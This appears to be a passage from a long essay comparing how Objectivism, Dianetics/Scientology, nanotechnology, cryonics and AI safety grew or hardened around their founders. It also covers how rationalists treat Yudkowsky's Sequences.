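Peikoff also inherited Rand's manuscripts and copyrights. The estate published a volume of her letters in 1995 and her journals, edited by David Harriman, in 1997. Sciabarra noticed that one journal entry, dated 20 January 1947, had already appeared in a magazine in 1984. When he compared the two versions, he found six alterations in a three-sentence paragraph, and the book had dropped a reference to the writer Albert Jay Nock.

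Burns later compared the published journals with the originals line by line. She found changes on "nearly every page", some of which significantly altered Rand's meaning, and concluded that the book was an interpretation of Rand rather than her own writing. Several posthumous books made from Rand's lectures and answers to questions had similar problems. *Objectivist Round-up, mid-January 2026*, a post on a critics' blog, reports that Harriman has said Peikoff directed the editing. This account is second-hand, but Peikoff's estate did approve the book. The movement forbade anyone to revise Rand's philosophy, yet it sold revised versions of her private notes that readers could not tell had been changed.

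For years, few outsiders could check the material in the Ayn Rand Institute's archive. In the 1990s the archive offered to let Sciabarra research Rand's college transcript on condition that he never publish what he found, and he refused. As late as 2016 it turned away another scholar, Robert Campbell, because he had been "disrespectful" of the institute and its scholars.

Burns had better luck when she applied in 2001 as a doctoral student, and found professional archivists who openly disapproved of the editing. She had to promise not to write a full biography, since ARI had commissioned one, and the estate insisted on reading her whole manuscript before it would let her quote unpublished material. It then approved all but two passages, the first time it had given such permission to an outside author of a full-length critical study. Burns guesses that Peikoff had realised that protecting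 Rand so closely was keeping scholars away. But she admits that she avoided interviewing people whom ARI shunned until her book was in press, so the control still had some effect on her research.

The archive has opened further since then. In 2020 it put an expanded edition of the letters online. New Ideal's *Expanded "Letters of Ayn Rand" Now Available Online* counts 590 letters, up from 538, with the cuts restored and an image of each original beside the transcript. By 2026 volunteers had made rough transcripts of more than 7,000 pages of Rand's papers, according to New Ideal's *Inside Ayn Rand's Writing Process* (2026), and her planning notes for her first novel were free to read. Readers can now check much more of the text, whether or not ARI approves of their opinions.

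### McCaskey and after

The next dispute also centred on Harriman. In 2010 he published *The Logical Leap*, a book on how physicists reason from particular experiments to general laws, with an introduction by Peikoff. John McCaskey, a member of ARI's board, had read drafts and told Harriman privately that the history was often wrong and that correcting it would damage the theory.

Harriman held that scientists cannot generalise properly while a concept is still half-formed. McCaskey disagreed, citing gravity as one example. He said that Galileo and others had worked with gravity as plain heaviness, without knowing its cause, and that Newton arrived at the causal definition later. On this reading, the concept is finished at the end of the discovery.

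Peikoff never discussed the book with McCaskey. In an email to a board member, he demanded that McCaskey leave the board and threatened to end his support for ARI otherwise. McCaskey resigned on 3 September 2010. In *Resignation from the Boards of ARI and the Anthem Foundation* (2010), he explained that ARI would suffer whether it gave in or refused.

Peikoff had no seat on the board of the Ayn Rand Institute (ARI). Parille (2010), in *The McCaskey Objectischism Part 2*, attributed his power to the copyrights and papers, which ARI could hardly do without. Peikoff confirmed that he had a veto when he protested, to show his restraint, that he had used it against only two people before McCaskey in ARI's 25 years.

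Peikoff's supporters thought he was right on the substance. In *Justice for Leonard Peikoff* (2011), Glenn Jorgensen defended the ultimatum, and in a later addendum he wrote that the fundamental issue was McCaskey's conflict with Rand's theory of knowledge. The Atlas Society's *The New Open Objectivism* replied that Rand had never dealt with many of the ideas in Harriman's book, yet Peikoff was defending them as part of Objectivism, which he had declared closed. In practice, it seems, new ideas could still be added to the system if Peikoff, as Rand's heir, approved them.

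Harriman reported in 2015 that he had corrected some errors in the book. So historical evidence from outside the movement did eventually have some effect, but the man who had pressed it had left the board long before.

The breaks continued in 2019, when ARI's board voted 11–0 to remove Carl Barney, a major donor, who then attacked ARI in public. Ghate and Binswanger responded with a general rule that outsiders cannot judge a private quarrel and should be suspicious of whoever takes it public first. The rule makes some sense, since nobody is under oath, but it favours whoever controls the organisation, because an expelled member has nowhere else to complain. Rand's 1968 letter also breaks the rule, since she publicly accused Branden of private misconduct that her readers could not check.

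The Ayn Rand Institute (ARI) still holds that Objectivism is a closed system. At its conference in July 2025, its president, Tal Tsfany, asked people not to add to Rand's philosophy and not to speak of "open Objectivism". He said they could add whatever they liked if they called it something else. As he described how others might distort Rand, the screen behind him showed the covers of books by Kelley, Burns and Sciabarra. Sciabarra, who calls himself a Rand scholar and not an Objectivist, wrote that he was honoured to be included.

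### What caused it?

Shermer blames the Objectivist belief that reason can reach final truth, in morals as well as in physics. Once Objectivists regard a principle as proved, they conclude that anyone who still disagrees must be reasoning badly, and that a person who won't correct the fault has no place in the group. Shermer himself accepts most of Rand's philosophy and rejects only this part.

Yudkowsky argued in *Guardians of Ayn Rand* that certainty alone does not make a group a cult, since chemists are about as certain of atoms as anyone can be of anything and have not become one. He thought that Rand's doctrines had little to do with Objectivism becoming a cult, and that any admired cause will drift towards becoming one unless its members actively work against it. In his view, Rand should have said, "Study science, not just me!"

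The chemistry example is weaker than it looks, because certainty may do far more damage in subjects where nobody can check the claims. A student who doubts that atoms exist can test the theory in a laboratory, but no experiment could have shown an NBI student that Richard Strauss's music was bad for the soul.

Yudkowsky's account fits 1968 well, when Rand was flattered and the moderates left, a process he calls evaporative cooling. It fits 1989 less well, because Rand had been dead for seven years and Peikoff justified the break with an argument about facts and values very close to the one Shermer describes. But Kelley also believed in objective values and reached the opposite conclusion, so the doctrine cannot have been enough by itself. Peikoff also had the estate, which gave him a means of enforcing his reading that Kelley lacked.

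Some evidence from the wider libertarian movement supports Yudkowsky. In Econlib's *Purges and Schisms* (2015), an economist recalls spending the summer of 1993 reading old libertarian magazines. He already knew about the purges around Rand, but the bad blood in the wider movement surprised him. That movement had no single founder or official doctrine, but many libertarians had come to politics through Rand's novels and could have picked up the habit of feuding from her.

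Rand denied that Objectivism was a cult. Ghate and Binswanger say that quarrels are normal among people who take ideas seriously, citing Thomas Jefferson and John Adams, who did not speak for a decade, and that it would be cultish if everybody agreed. This fairly answers anyone who believes Objectivists all think alike, but the comparison is weak because neither Jefferson nor Adams owned the Declaration of Independence in the way Rand claimed Objectivism as her own.

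The most careful reply is a web page by Anthony Mason, *Objectivism: The Cult Comparison*, which checks Objectivism against nineteen warning signs from two lists by anti-cult groups. Mason finds one full match, its private vocabulary, and three partial matches. He was assessing present-day Objectivists in general, most of whom have only read the books and perhaps joined a college club. He concedes that a few more signs may have been true of Rand's inner circle in the 1950s and 1960s. His verdict is surely right for ordinary readers of *Atlas Shrugged*, who have nothing to be expelled from, but Kelley and McCaskey had positions to lose.

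## How did Dianetics turn from an open practice into an authoritarian sect?

Dianetics started out much looser than Ayn Rand's inner circle, which met in her home and wanted her approval from the beginning. In 1950 the American science fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard (1911–1986) published it as a method of psychotherapy that two friends could try on each other at home, and many thousands of people did so without asking him. About five years later he was deciding who could practise it, and by 1965 he had forbidden anyone to alter it.

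The sociologist Roy Wallis developed the fullest theory of how a loose following becomes an authoritarian sect. In *The Road to Total Freedom* (1976), he argued that loose groups tend to fall apart, and that a leader who tightens control is trying to hold the group together and keep his own position in it.

### How Wallis studied Scientology

Wallis relied mainly on documents, including court records and the newsletters and letters that early enthusiasts had kept. He also interviewed 83 people, of whom 35 had joined in the Dianetics period, 43 had joined later, and five had never been committed members. A former member suggested the first people to interview, and they suggested others. He sent about 150 questionnaires and got only 46 back, partly because his mailing list was eight years out of date. He enrolled in an introductory course at the movement's English headquarters, but left after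 two days because he could not go on without lying about what he believed.

These methods are good for reconstructing quarrels, because quarrels leave letters behind, but poor for estimating how many members were content. The Church of Scientology commissioned a reply from J. L. Simmons, a sociologist and Scientologist, which Wallis printed as an appendix. Simmons objected that Wallis had listened too much to hostile former members and had turned down an offer to interview more than 4,000 believers. Wallis answered that the offer had never been that clear to him, and that he could check informants' accounts against documents and other informants. His answer is fair for dates and resignations but weaker for motives, including the central claim that Hubbard tightened control to protect his status.

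Wallis also showed the Church his manuscript, partly because he feared a libel suit, and negotiated over it for months. He changed his description of Hubbard as "obsessed" with communism to "preoccupied" with it, and cut a comparison with the Nazi party. The book may therefore be milder in places than his own opinion.

### The power to declare heresy

Wallis sorted groups by whether the surrounding society considers them respectable or deviant, and by whether their members think the group is the only path to the truth or one of several.

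| | Respectable | Deviant |
|---|---|---|
| Members see it as the only path (uniquely legitimate) | Church | Sect |
| Members see it as one path among several (pluralistically legitimate) | Denomination | Cult |

Earlier sociologists had defined cults and sects by their theology, so that a cult had alien beliefs and a sect had a purer version of the local religion. By that definition, a cult could never become a sect. Wallis's scheme does not depend on what members believe, so a group can move from one category to another while keeping much of its doctrine. He also meant the scheme to cover politics, and counted the Bolsheviks in power as the equivalent of a church.

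A cult in this sense has what Wallis called *epistemological individualism*, meaning that each member is the final authority on what is true. If a member of a spiritualist circle decides that reincarnation is nonsense, nobody has the standing to call her a heretic. In a sect, which has *epistemological authoritarianism*, some person or body has a recognised right to declare heresy.

Wallis thought cults have three weaknesses. Their doctrine differs so little from neighbouring ideas that members mix it with other things until nothing distinctive is left. Members are often more loyal to the local teacher who treats them than to the founder, so a teacher who leaves can take followers along. Most members are only half committed and drift away once they feel better or lose interest.

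A leader can deal with all three by announcing a new revelation that only he has access to. Other people's additions then count as errors. The doctrine grows from a technique into an account of the whole universe, which gives members a reason to stay after their headaches have gone. A central office takes over interpretation and training, and independent teachers become its staff or recruiters.

### The book and the amateurs

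In *Dianetics: The Modern Science of Mental Health* (1950), Hubbard divided the mind in two. The analytical mind reasons perfectly, but it shuts off during pain or unconsciousness. The reactive mind then records everything in what Hubbard called an *engram*. In one of his examples, a dog knocks over two-year-old Mary and bites her as a car drives past. Later in life, when she is tired, a barking dog or a similar car gives her a headache, and she doesn't know why. A Dianetic therapist, or *auditor*, would send Mary back to the incident and have her recount it until it lost its force. A person with no engrams left was *clear*, with a perfect memory and no psychosomatic illness.

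Parts of Dianetics resembled earlier theories. John W. Campbell, who introduced it to the readers of his magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, told a doctor privately that the approach drew on some of Freud's very early work. The idea that the reactive mind "thinks in identities" may come partly from general semantics, since Korzybski blamed many human troubles on treating different things as identical. Wallis could not establish how much Hubbard had borrowed, because Hubbard claimed the theory as his own. Hubbard did later list Korzybski among his sources, along with Aristotle, Newton and Confucius.

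The two movements shared readers. When a Dianetics newsletter surveyed its subscribers in 1952, 102 of the 198 who replied had read Hayakawa and 91 had read Korzybski. Over half of the 31 early Dianeticists Wallis interviewed about their backgrounds had already tried systems such as Theosophy, Christian Science or hypnosis. They fit his description of people who pick what they like from each system and move on.

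Hubbard and his associates opened a Foundation in Elizabeth, New Jersey, in April 1950 to sell training and therapy. Its graduates received a certificate and could practise wherever they liked. Amateurs set up their own groups, apparently on the model of science fiction fan clubs, and at least seventeen newsletters circulated in America. When British enthusiasts planned a national body in 1952, they rejected any central organisation with authority over members.

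*Crisis and Transition*, Wallis's chapter on the break-up of the amateur community, mentions practitioners who combined Dianetics with Gestalt therapy, special diets or Hawaiian magic, and a group that took up alchemy. One man sold a book called *Dianetics Perfected*. Hubbard's most serious rival was Ronald Howes of Minneapolis, whose auditor declared him clear in January 1952. Admirers believed Howes could read thoughts. He reported that he was trying to regrow his missing teeth, but that so far his gums had only become sore. Many Dianeticists travelled to see him, and some wondered whether he would replace Hubbard, until a police investigation revealed that he had falsely claimed to have a doctorate.

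### Winter and Purcell

Joseph Winter, a Michigan doctor, was one of Hubbard's first allies. He went to New Jersey in October 1949 and spent about three hours a day on the couch. He had nightmares of being choked, which convinced him that Dianetics could produce effects. He submitted papers on it to two medical journals, and both rejected them.

Winter resigned from the Foundation's board a year later. He had come to doubt that anyone could become clear, and suspected that much of what patients experienced came from suggestion. He worried about poorly trained auditors, and about a vitamin compound called "Guk" that the Foundation was handing out. He also complained that the Foundation, which was supposed to do scientific research, was looking into whether patients benefited from recalling deaths in earlier lives. When he protested, he gathered that his colleagues thought he was "acting as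 a deterrent to the progress of the Foundation". Winter went into private practice in Manhattan, where he combined Dianetics with psychoanalysis and general semantics, and eventually dropped Dianetics.

A recording of Hubbard at work in 1951 supports Winter's suspicion about suggestion. In the part of the transcript that Wallis prints, a woman says she is imagining being a baby and guesses that there was a crib. Hubbard asks who comes in, what her mother is saying, and whether it is in a different language. The woman says it is, and when he presses her for the first word, she laughs and comes up with "Maboushsa". Wallis thought that auditors coached patients in this way without realising it.

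By then the Foundation was running out of money. Hubbard had presented Sonya Bianca to a large audience in Los Angeles as a clear, and she had failed simple tests of memory. Applications fell from the beginning of 1951. Campbell resigned in March, and Hubbard left for Cuba in April. Don Purcell, a businessman in Wichita, Kansas, rescued the Foundation, moved it there and became its president.

Purcell wanted to spend no more than the Foundation earned. Hubbard invented techniques faster than students could learn them, started his own fund-raising schemes, and insisted on pursuing past lives despite protests from Purcell and others. Hubbard resigned in February 1952, and Purcell put the Foundation into bankruptcy. At the auction that April, Purcell bought its assets, including the right to publish Hubbard's book, for $6,124. Two years after founding Dianetics, Hubbard had lost control of its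 main text. Purcell's magazine later published a complaint that Hubbard's aim had always been "to limit Dianetics to the Authority of his teachings".

### A new revelation

Hubbard moved to Phoenix, Arizona, and set up an association to teach what he called Scientology. Its central idea was the *thetan*, an immortal spirit that has lived in millions of bodies and forgotten its powers.

Hubbard's technique had been leading him towards past lives. He taught that once a patient had erased the earliest engram, the others would soon be erased too. When patients relived their births and were still not clear, it seemed to follow that there must be an older engram, so auditors went back to the womb and then to conception. When that failed too, they had to look in an earlier life. Auditors took each failure as evidence of an older engram, so no failure could count against the theory.

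In Wallis's account, the revelation gave Hubbard an authority that rivals like Howes could not match. The auction suggests a simpler reason as well, since Purcell owned the book and the Foundation's name, and Hubbard needed something to teach that Purcell did not own.

Without Hubbard, Purcell's Foundation had only 112 active members by 1954. Purcell lost interest in Dianetics that year and returned the copyrights to Hubbard. The amateurs had wrongly predicted in their newsletters that Dianetics would progress "with or without Hubbard". But the decline had begun well before he left, as people found that they were not becoming clear.

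Hubbard tightened the rules as he recovered his property. In October 1954 his association told amateur groups that only its members had a right to use Scientology, and that groups must send in monthly reports. It revoked the certificates of independent-minded practitioners. One of its magazines advised members to sue unauthorised groups, and explained that the purpose was "to harass and discourage rather than to win". According to *Crisis and Transition*, the last independent British group disbanded in 1955. Some measures failed. Few auditors would sign a $5,000 bond for good behaviour. An association of Californian auditors refused to dissolve and was still practising early Dianetics when Wallis wrote, though with fewer and fewer members.

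A former member of the committee that revoked certificates gave a more sympathetic explanation, telling Wallis that some practitioners were still really psychologists or Rosicrucians and that the committee was trying to establish what Scientology was. Freud had given a similar reason for wanting Adler and Jung to use other names for their work, but Hubbard's association tried to stop independents from practising at all.

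Hubbard also changed the auditor's job. Dianetics had depended on the auditor's skill, and patients became attached to good auditors. In Scientology, auditors read out standard commands from Hubbard's lists and watched the needle of an electrical device, the E-meter. Course instructors were not allowed to explain the material in their own words and had to refer puzzled students to the right passage in Hubbard. These changes made auditors easy to replace and less able to lead a breakaway group. The Church, however, told Wallis that its requirements for auditors had risen. Independent practitioners could teach only the lower levels and earned a commission for sending their clients to the central organisation.

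Many of those who objected to these changes moved on to other systems, so those who stayed were the ones who minded least. One American who went to Phoenix to study Dianetics, and was taught Scientology instead, told Wallis she could not see much difference between them.

### The ban on altering the method

In February 1965 Hubbard issued two policy letters that made it a general rule to follow his method faithfully. The first, "Keeping Scientology Working", opens a 1990 staff training pack, *Welcome to the Sea Org Tapes*, under a notice that the letter "means what it says". The second, a week later, defined *squirreling* as "altering Scientology, offbeat practices", and called it destructive to a workable system. Howes and the amateurs had openly altered Hubbard's method in 1952, but doing so was now an offence.

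Hubbard enforced discipline through a department called Ethics. *The Foster Report*, the 1971 report of a British government inquiry, describes Ethics courts that assigned offenders to a "Lower Condition", and each condition carried its own penalties. It also lists the people whom Scientologists regarded as enemies, including former members and any outsider who expressed doubt about whether Scientology was true or effective. By then the movement was dogmatic, since members could not revise the founder's claims and lost their standing if they tried.

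But Hubbard's ban on changes left open who decides what counts as a change. David Miscavige has led Scientology since soon after Hubbard's death. In 2023 Rinder, a former Church spokesman, quoted the 1965 definition in *According to L. Ron Hubbard David Miscavige Is a Suppressive Squirrel* and accused Miscavige of systematically altering procedures that Hubbard had been satisfied with. Whether or not the accusation is true, a critic who had left the Church could use Hubbard's rule as readily as its leader could. In practice, the person who controls the organisation decides what counts as a change, much as Peikoff did for Objectivism.

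### Does the theory work for secular movements?

Wallis's theory can apply to secular movements because it depends on whether someone has a recognised right to declare heresy, not on belief in gods or spirits. A secular leader can claim that right as the inventor of a method or the heir to its copyrights. The theory implies that a secular movement with vague boundaries, popular local teachers and half-committed members will tend either to be absorbed into its surroundings, as general semantics largely was, or to develop a strong central authority. Signs of a strong central authority would be a central body that takes over all teaching, a technique that grows into an explanation of everything, and members who learn to think of outside ideas as dangerous.

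A secular leader would probably find it harder than Hubbard did to turn an open practice into an authoritarian sect. An auditor cannot easily contradict someone who claims to have seen the thetan's distant past, but a leader who claims only to reason well has to give reasons that other people can examine. Hubbard also had power over auditors because they needed his certificates to practise for pay. A movement whose members earn their living elsewhere lacks that power over them.

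The theory is weakest on why some leaders tighten control and others don't. Howes had devoted followers and made no attempt to organise them. Spiritualism and New Thought, a family of American mental-healing groups, had all the weaknesses of a cult and stayed loosely organised for generations, so loose organisation need not be fatal. Wallis stressed how closely early Dianetics resembled both, and claimed only that the sectarian strategy appeals to some leaders. His other examples of the strategy, Christian Science and the Unity School of Christianity, show that Hubbard was not the only leader to use it. Mary Baker Eddy, the founder of Christian Science, replaced preachers with readers and regulated even which words they stressed. But both movements became sects, so they cannot show how often leaders in the same position chose otherwise.

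Wallis's own evidence also suggests that Hubbard wanted control before he had a crisis to solve. The 1950 book already warned readers not to mix Dianetics with other therapies. By that November, when the movement was barely six months old, the Foundation had a Board of Ethics to check that auditors followed standard procedure, and Hubbard was calling unapproved versions "Black Dianetics". The board achieved little because auditors did not yet need anything it could take away.

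## How do a founder's ideas become an ordinary research field?

Hubbard wanted a permanent say over who could use his method, but in many successful fields the founder no longer matters to the people working in them. A geneticist can spend her career without reading Gregor Mendel, and nobody asks whether her results are loyal to him. Universities train and pay her, she can disagree with her teachers in journals, and a stranger's experiment can disprove her theory.

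### A theory of intellectual movements

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) tried to explain when new ideas win a lasting place among scholars. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. They expect resistance because people who want to change what a discipline studies are also asking for a share of its jobs, money and attention. They also hold that such movements are temporary, and by their definition a movement that wins everyone over is no longer a movement.

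Their theory consists of four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main intellectual trends of their day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when its members can get resources such as research money, jobs and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can spend time with potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments.
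4. Its success depends on members describing their ideas in ways that speak to the concerns of people already in the field.

None of the four refers to a founder. General semantics did well on the third through its seminars, but badly on the second because it lacked money. It probably did badly on the fourth too, because it is hard to win support for a plan to reform every other discipline from the people who work in them.

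The blog post *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that these propositions are useful generalisations and not a "general theory", because they leave out how particular institutions and networks bring about change. We can know that money helps a movement, for instance, without knowing whether it helps by paying students or by making the subject look respectable. The fourth proposition also risks being circular, because no case could count against it if the only sign that a description speaks to people's concerns is that it persuaded them.

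MIRI, which was trying to interest researchers in an unusual subject of its own, noticed the theory. In a 2014 interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, MIRI's then director, Luke Muehlhauser, relayed the caveat that the propositions were "merely a starting point". They seemed promising given known cases, but Frickel and Gross had not studied such movements comprehensively.

Frickel told him that case studies do not produce general knowledge, because each one describes a single instance in detail. On their own, they show little about the wider political and institutional forces that make movements rise or fail. Frickel wanted studies that compared disciplines and countries, and a record of movements over several decades, like the records of strikes and marches that sociologists have compiled from old newspapers. He had not yet worked out how to identify intellectual movements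 systematically enough to count them.

Frickel also thought that new ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances. He considered a good idea necessary but not enough, and thought it largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. If he is right, any new field needs institutes, newsletters and conferences, even though these can make a founder's followers look like a sect.

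### Nanotechnology without its founder

Molecular nanotechnology is probably the closest technical parallel to the early rationalist movement. It too began with an outsider's popular writing about a powerful future technology, and with a nonprofit near San Francisco.

As a student at MIT in the 1970s, Eric Drexler worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who was designing space colonies. In 1981 Drexler published a paper in a leading scientific journal, arguing that engineers could design proteins to build molecular machines, which could then build more precise machines. His book for general readers, *Engines of Creation* (1986), described tiny "assemblers" that would place atoms one by one and make almost anything the laws of nature allow. The historian W. Patrick McCray, in *California Dreamin’*, calls the book the field's "canonical text", and *Time* called it a bible.

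Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto the same year. Their support came largely from people in the computer industry, including the founders of the software companies Autodesk and Lotus, and programmers who had made a few million dollars when their employers went public. Peterson thought such people loved the idea of doing with atoms what they already did with bits. Nobody could yet build Drexler's machines, so he and his allies relied on computer models. His technical book, *Nanosystems*, won a publishers' award in 1992 as the best book in computer science, although he most needed to convince chemists.

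In January 2000 President Clinton announced a national programme of research at the nanoscale, and governments and companies around the world followed with billions of dollars. The scientists and officials who planned the American programme largely ignored Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology. So the word "nanotechnology" became respectable and attracted a great deal of money, but very little of it went to Drexler's programme. Drexler stopped mattering because other people took over the word, not because they had absorbed his ideas, as happened with Mendel in genetics.

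Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It has remained marginal since Californian enthusiasts froze a retired psychology professor in January 1967. About fifty years later, companies had preserved only around 250 people.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at cryonics and nanotechnology for the Open Philanthropy Project (later renamed Coefficient Giving). He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. He found that advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology had sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields (cryobiologists and chemists, respectively). Many of those scientists resented seeing unproven ideas get more attention than their own work, and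 some wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money.

According to a history by a cryonicist, cryobiologists then worked to keep cryonicists out of their field. They called cryonicists frauds until threatened with a lawsuit, changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser points out that the cryonicist who wrote this history may be biased.

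He tentatively concluded that a young field should do solid technical work before seeking publicity, and should not insult the scientists whose help it will need. He was very unsure that these mistakes had made much difference, since both fields may have grown slowly because their central claims were doubtful. The lesson also fits Drexler imperfectly, since his journal paper came out five years before his popular book. But McCray describes Drexler's early writings as short on scientific detail, and Drexler was not doing laboratory research.

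Two successes in the same set of case studies complicate the advice about insults. Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, became part of mainstream legal scholarship in the 1980s. Yet one of its scholars recalled that economists would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles saying everyone in the field was completely wrong, and that the lawyers would reply that they were only 80% wrong. Bioethicists also annoyed many doctors, but they took over the teaching of medical ethics within about a decade. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By 1984, about 84% did.

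The critics of family law published in law reviews, where lawyers could answer them. Their field also had a gifted organiser, Henry Manne, who ran seminars to teach economics to law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. The bioethicists were lucky because the American Medical Association had left medical ethics to each doctor's conscience, and nobody was defending the subject against outsiders. Offending neighbouring fields is probably most dangerous for a movement that has few results and wants to enter journals and societies those fields control.

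### What happens when a leading scientist dies

One person can dominate a small area even in a mature science. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified, from 12,935 elite researchers, the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61.

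Azoulay and colleagues then defined each star's research areas. They took the papers from the star's laboratory in the five years before the star died, and used the US National Library of Medicine's software to find other papers with similar content. One was a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. The software linked it to 72 others. They treated each cluster as a separate area, which gave them 3,076 in total.

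For comparison, they built 31,142 areas in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. They chose papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, by scientists of about the same age. The figures below show how output changed after a star's death relative to these comparison areas. The grants are from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

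| Who did the work | Change in papers | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| People who had ever written a paper with the star | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2%, not statistically significant | +4.7%, not statistically significant |

The extra papers came mainly from scientists who were new to the area. They took up its usual questions but drew on newer ideas from outside it, and often did not cite the star at all. Their work was also unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom three-quarters hardly changed.

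The stars had seldom been in a position to block the outsiders who stayed away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH funding panel and only three edited a journal. But the increase was about 13% where the star had been among the more highly cited, and less than 4% for the others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure, even one who does nothing to stop them.

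A star's former co-authors could still matter after the star's death. Outsiders did not publish more in areas where former co-authors of the most eminent stars had recently served on NIH panels. This is only a correlation, and the estimate is imprecise because there were few such areas.

Something like deference therefore seems to occur in sciences that have no sacred texts and expel nobody. However, the study measured where people chose to work, not what they believed. An outsider may think the star is wrong and still keep away out of caution rather than deference, because she expects to lose the competition for grants and attention.

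The deaths did not make science as a whole more productive either. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so they had moved their effort from other topics. Azoulay and colleagues also accept that a dominant figure may help a field in its early years, by giving researchers shared assumptions and methods to build on. They warn against applying their results to sciences where people work alone or depend on very expensive equipment.

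Within five years, though, outsiders had fully made up for the papers that the star's collaborators were no longer writing. A dead scientist's friends can discourage newcomers but cannot forbid them to use the ideas, because nobody inherits a research area as Peikoff inherited Rand's copyrights.

### How far has AI safety come?

AI safety began with some of the same disadvantages as nanotechnology. Yudkowsky reached many of its future researchers through popular writing, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

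The field now meets most of Frickel and Gross's conditions, but the complaint from high-status scholars came late. A self-taught outsider started the movement, and established academics took up the subject afterwards, among them the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. This order is not what the first proposition would lead one to expect, but it does not refute the proposition, which is only about what makes a movement more likely.

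Resources are no longer scarce. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder, though the article is critical of the field.) AI companies and nonprofits employ safety researchers, and the companies pay far better than universities. These jobs have caused disputes, but the researchers who hold them do not depend on Yudkowsky's approval for their income.

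The field also has many ways to recruit people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

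The best evidence on academic standing comes from counts of conference papers. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the AI conferences it covers accepted 34 papers on AI safety in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the rise came after 2023. Much of this research uses benchmarks or examines the insides of models, and machine learning researchers already know these methods, so the fourth condition seems to hold as well.

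Better framing may not be the cause, though. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) attributes part of the growth in publications since 2016 to the spread of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. As AI systems became powerful and widely used, researchers had reasons to study their safety even if they had never heard of Yudkowsky.

Many of the people who write these papers may not belong to any movement. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which studied who writes papers with whom, had to exclude everyone with only one paper in its collection of AI safety and AI ethics papers. That left 4,564 people, or 22% of the authors. A fast-growing field will always have many newcomers, and some will stay, but a field in which most authors have written only one paper is hard for any founder to supervise.

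Despite this growth, the name "AI safety" could still become attached to more tractable work, as happened with nanotechnology, leaving the original worry to a small group. Counting papers cannot rule this out, because a count of safety research might include papers on making chatbots refuse rude requests as well as papers on preventing human extinction.

The older community also still keeps some distance from universities. Many of its members publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, because conferences take months to review a paper and they think there is little time left. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not submit to the usual conferences, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how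 AI models work inside, keep reinventing existing methods. These habits resemble those Muehlhauser warned about, and they make it easier for a whole group to share a mistake.

Much of the field's money comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, so researchers who do not need the founder's approval may still need a funder's. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must also win the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. But those the members turn away can still submit the same work to machine learning conferences and look for posts at universities or companies.

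## How do rationalists treat Yudkowsky's writings and authority?

AI safety researchers can now build a career without Yudkowsky's approval, but the rationalist community still sends newcomers to his essays first. In *How can we think better on purpose?*, a page for new readers, LessWrong's team recommends the collected Sequences to every user. Followers of Korzybski and Rand did much the same with their founders' books. The rationalists differ mainly in who may change the text and in how few people need a certificate.

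### From blog posts to a book

For about two years Yudkowsky wrote roughly a post a day, and readers could point out mistakes in the comments under each one, where later readers would find the objections. In 2015 MIRI collected some of the posts in an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It has 333 essays, according to LessWrong's *Rationality*, which is a bit under half of what he wrote for the two blogs in those years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI reordered them and rewrote a little.

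In the preface, Yudkowsky described five of the "large number of things I did completely wrong". The biggest was explaining the theory of clear thinking when the hard part was working out how to practise it. He had also used impressive, abstract problems as examples, although people learn a skill more easily on everyday ones. He had written too much about belief and too little about action, and had organised the material badly. He had also been openly scornful of ideas he considered stupid, and he now worried about building communities that mock unpopular outside views.

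That is very different from Peikoff's claim that a philosophy's author settles its principles permanently. But all five mistakes concern teaching, emphasis or tone, and Yudkowsky did not name any factual claim in the essays that he had come to think was false.

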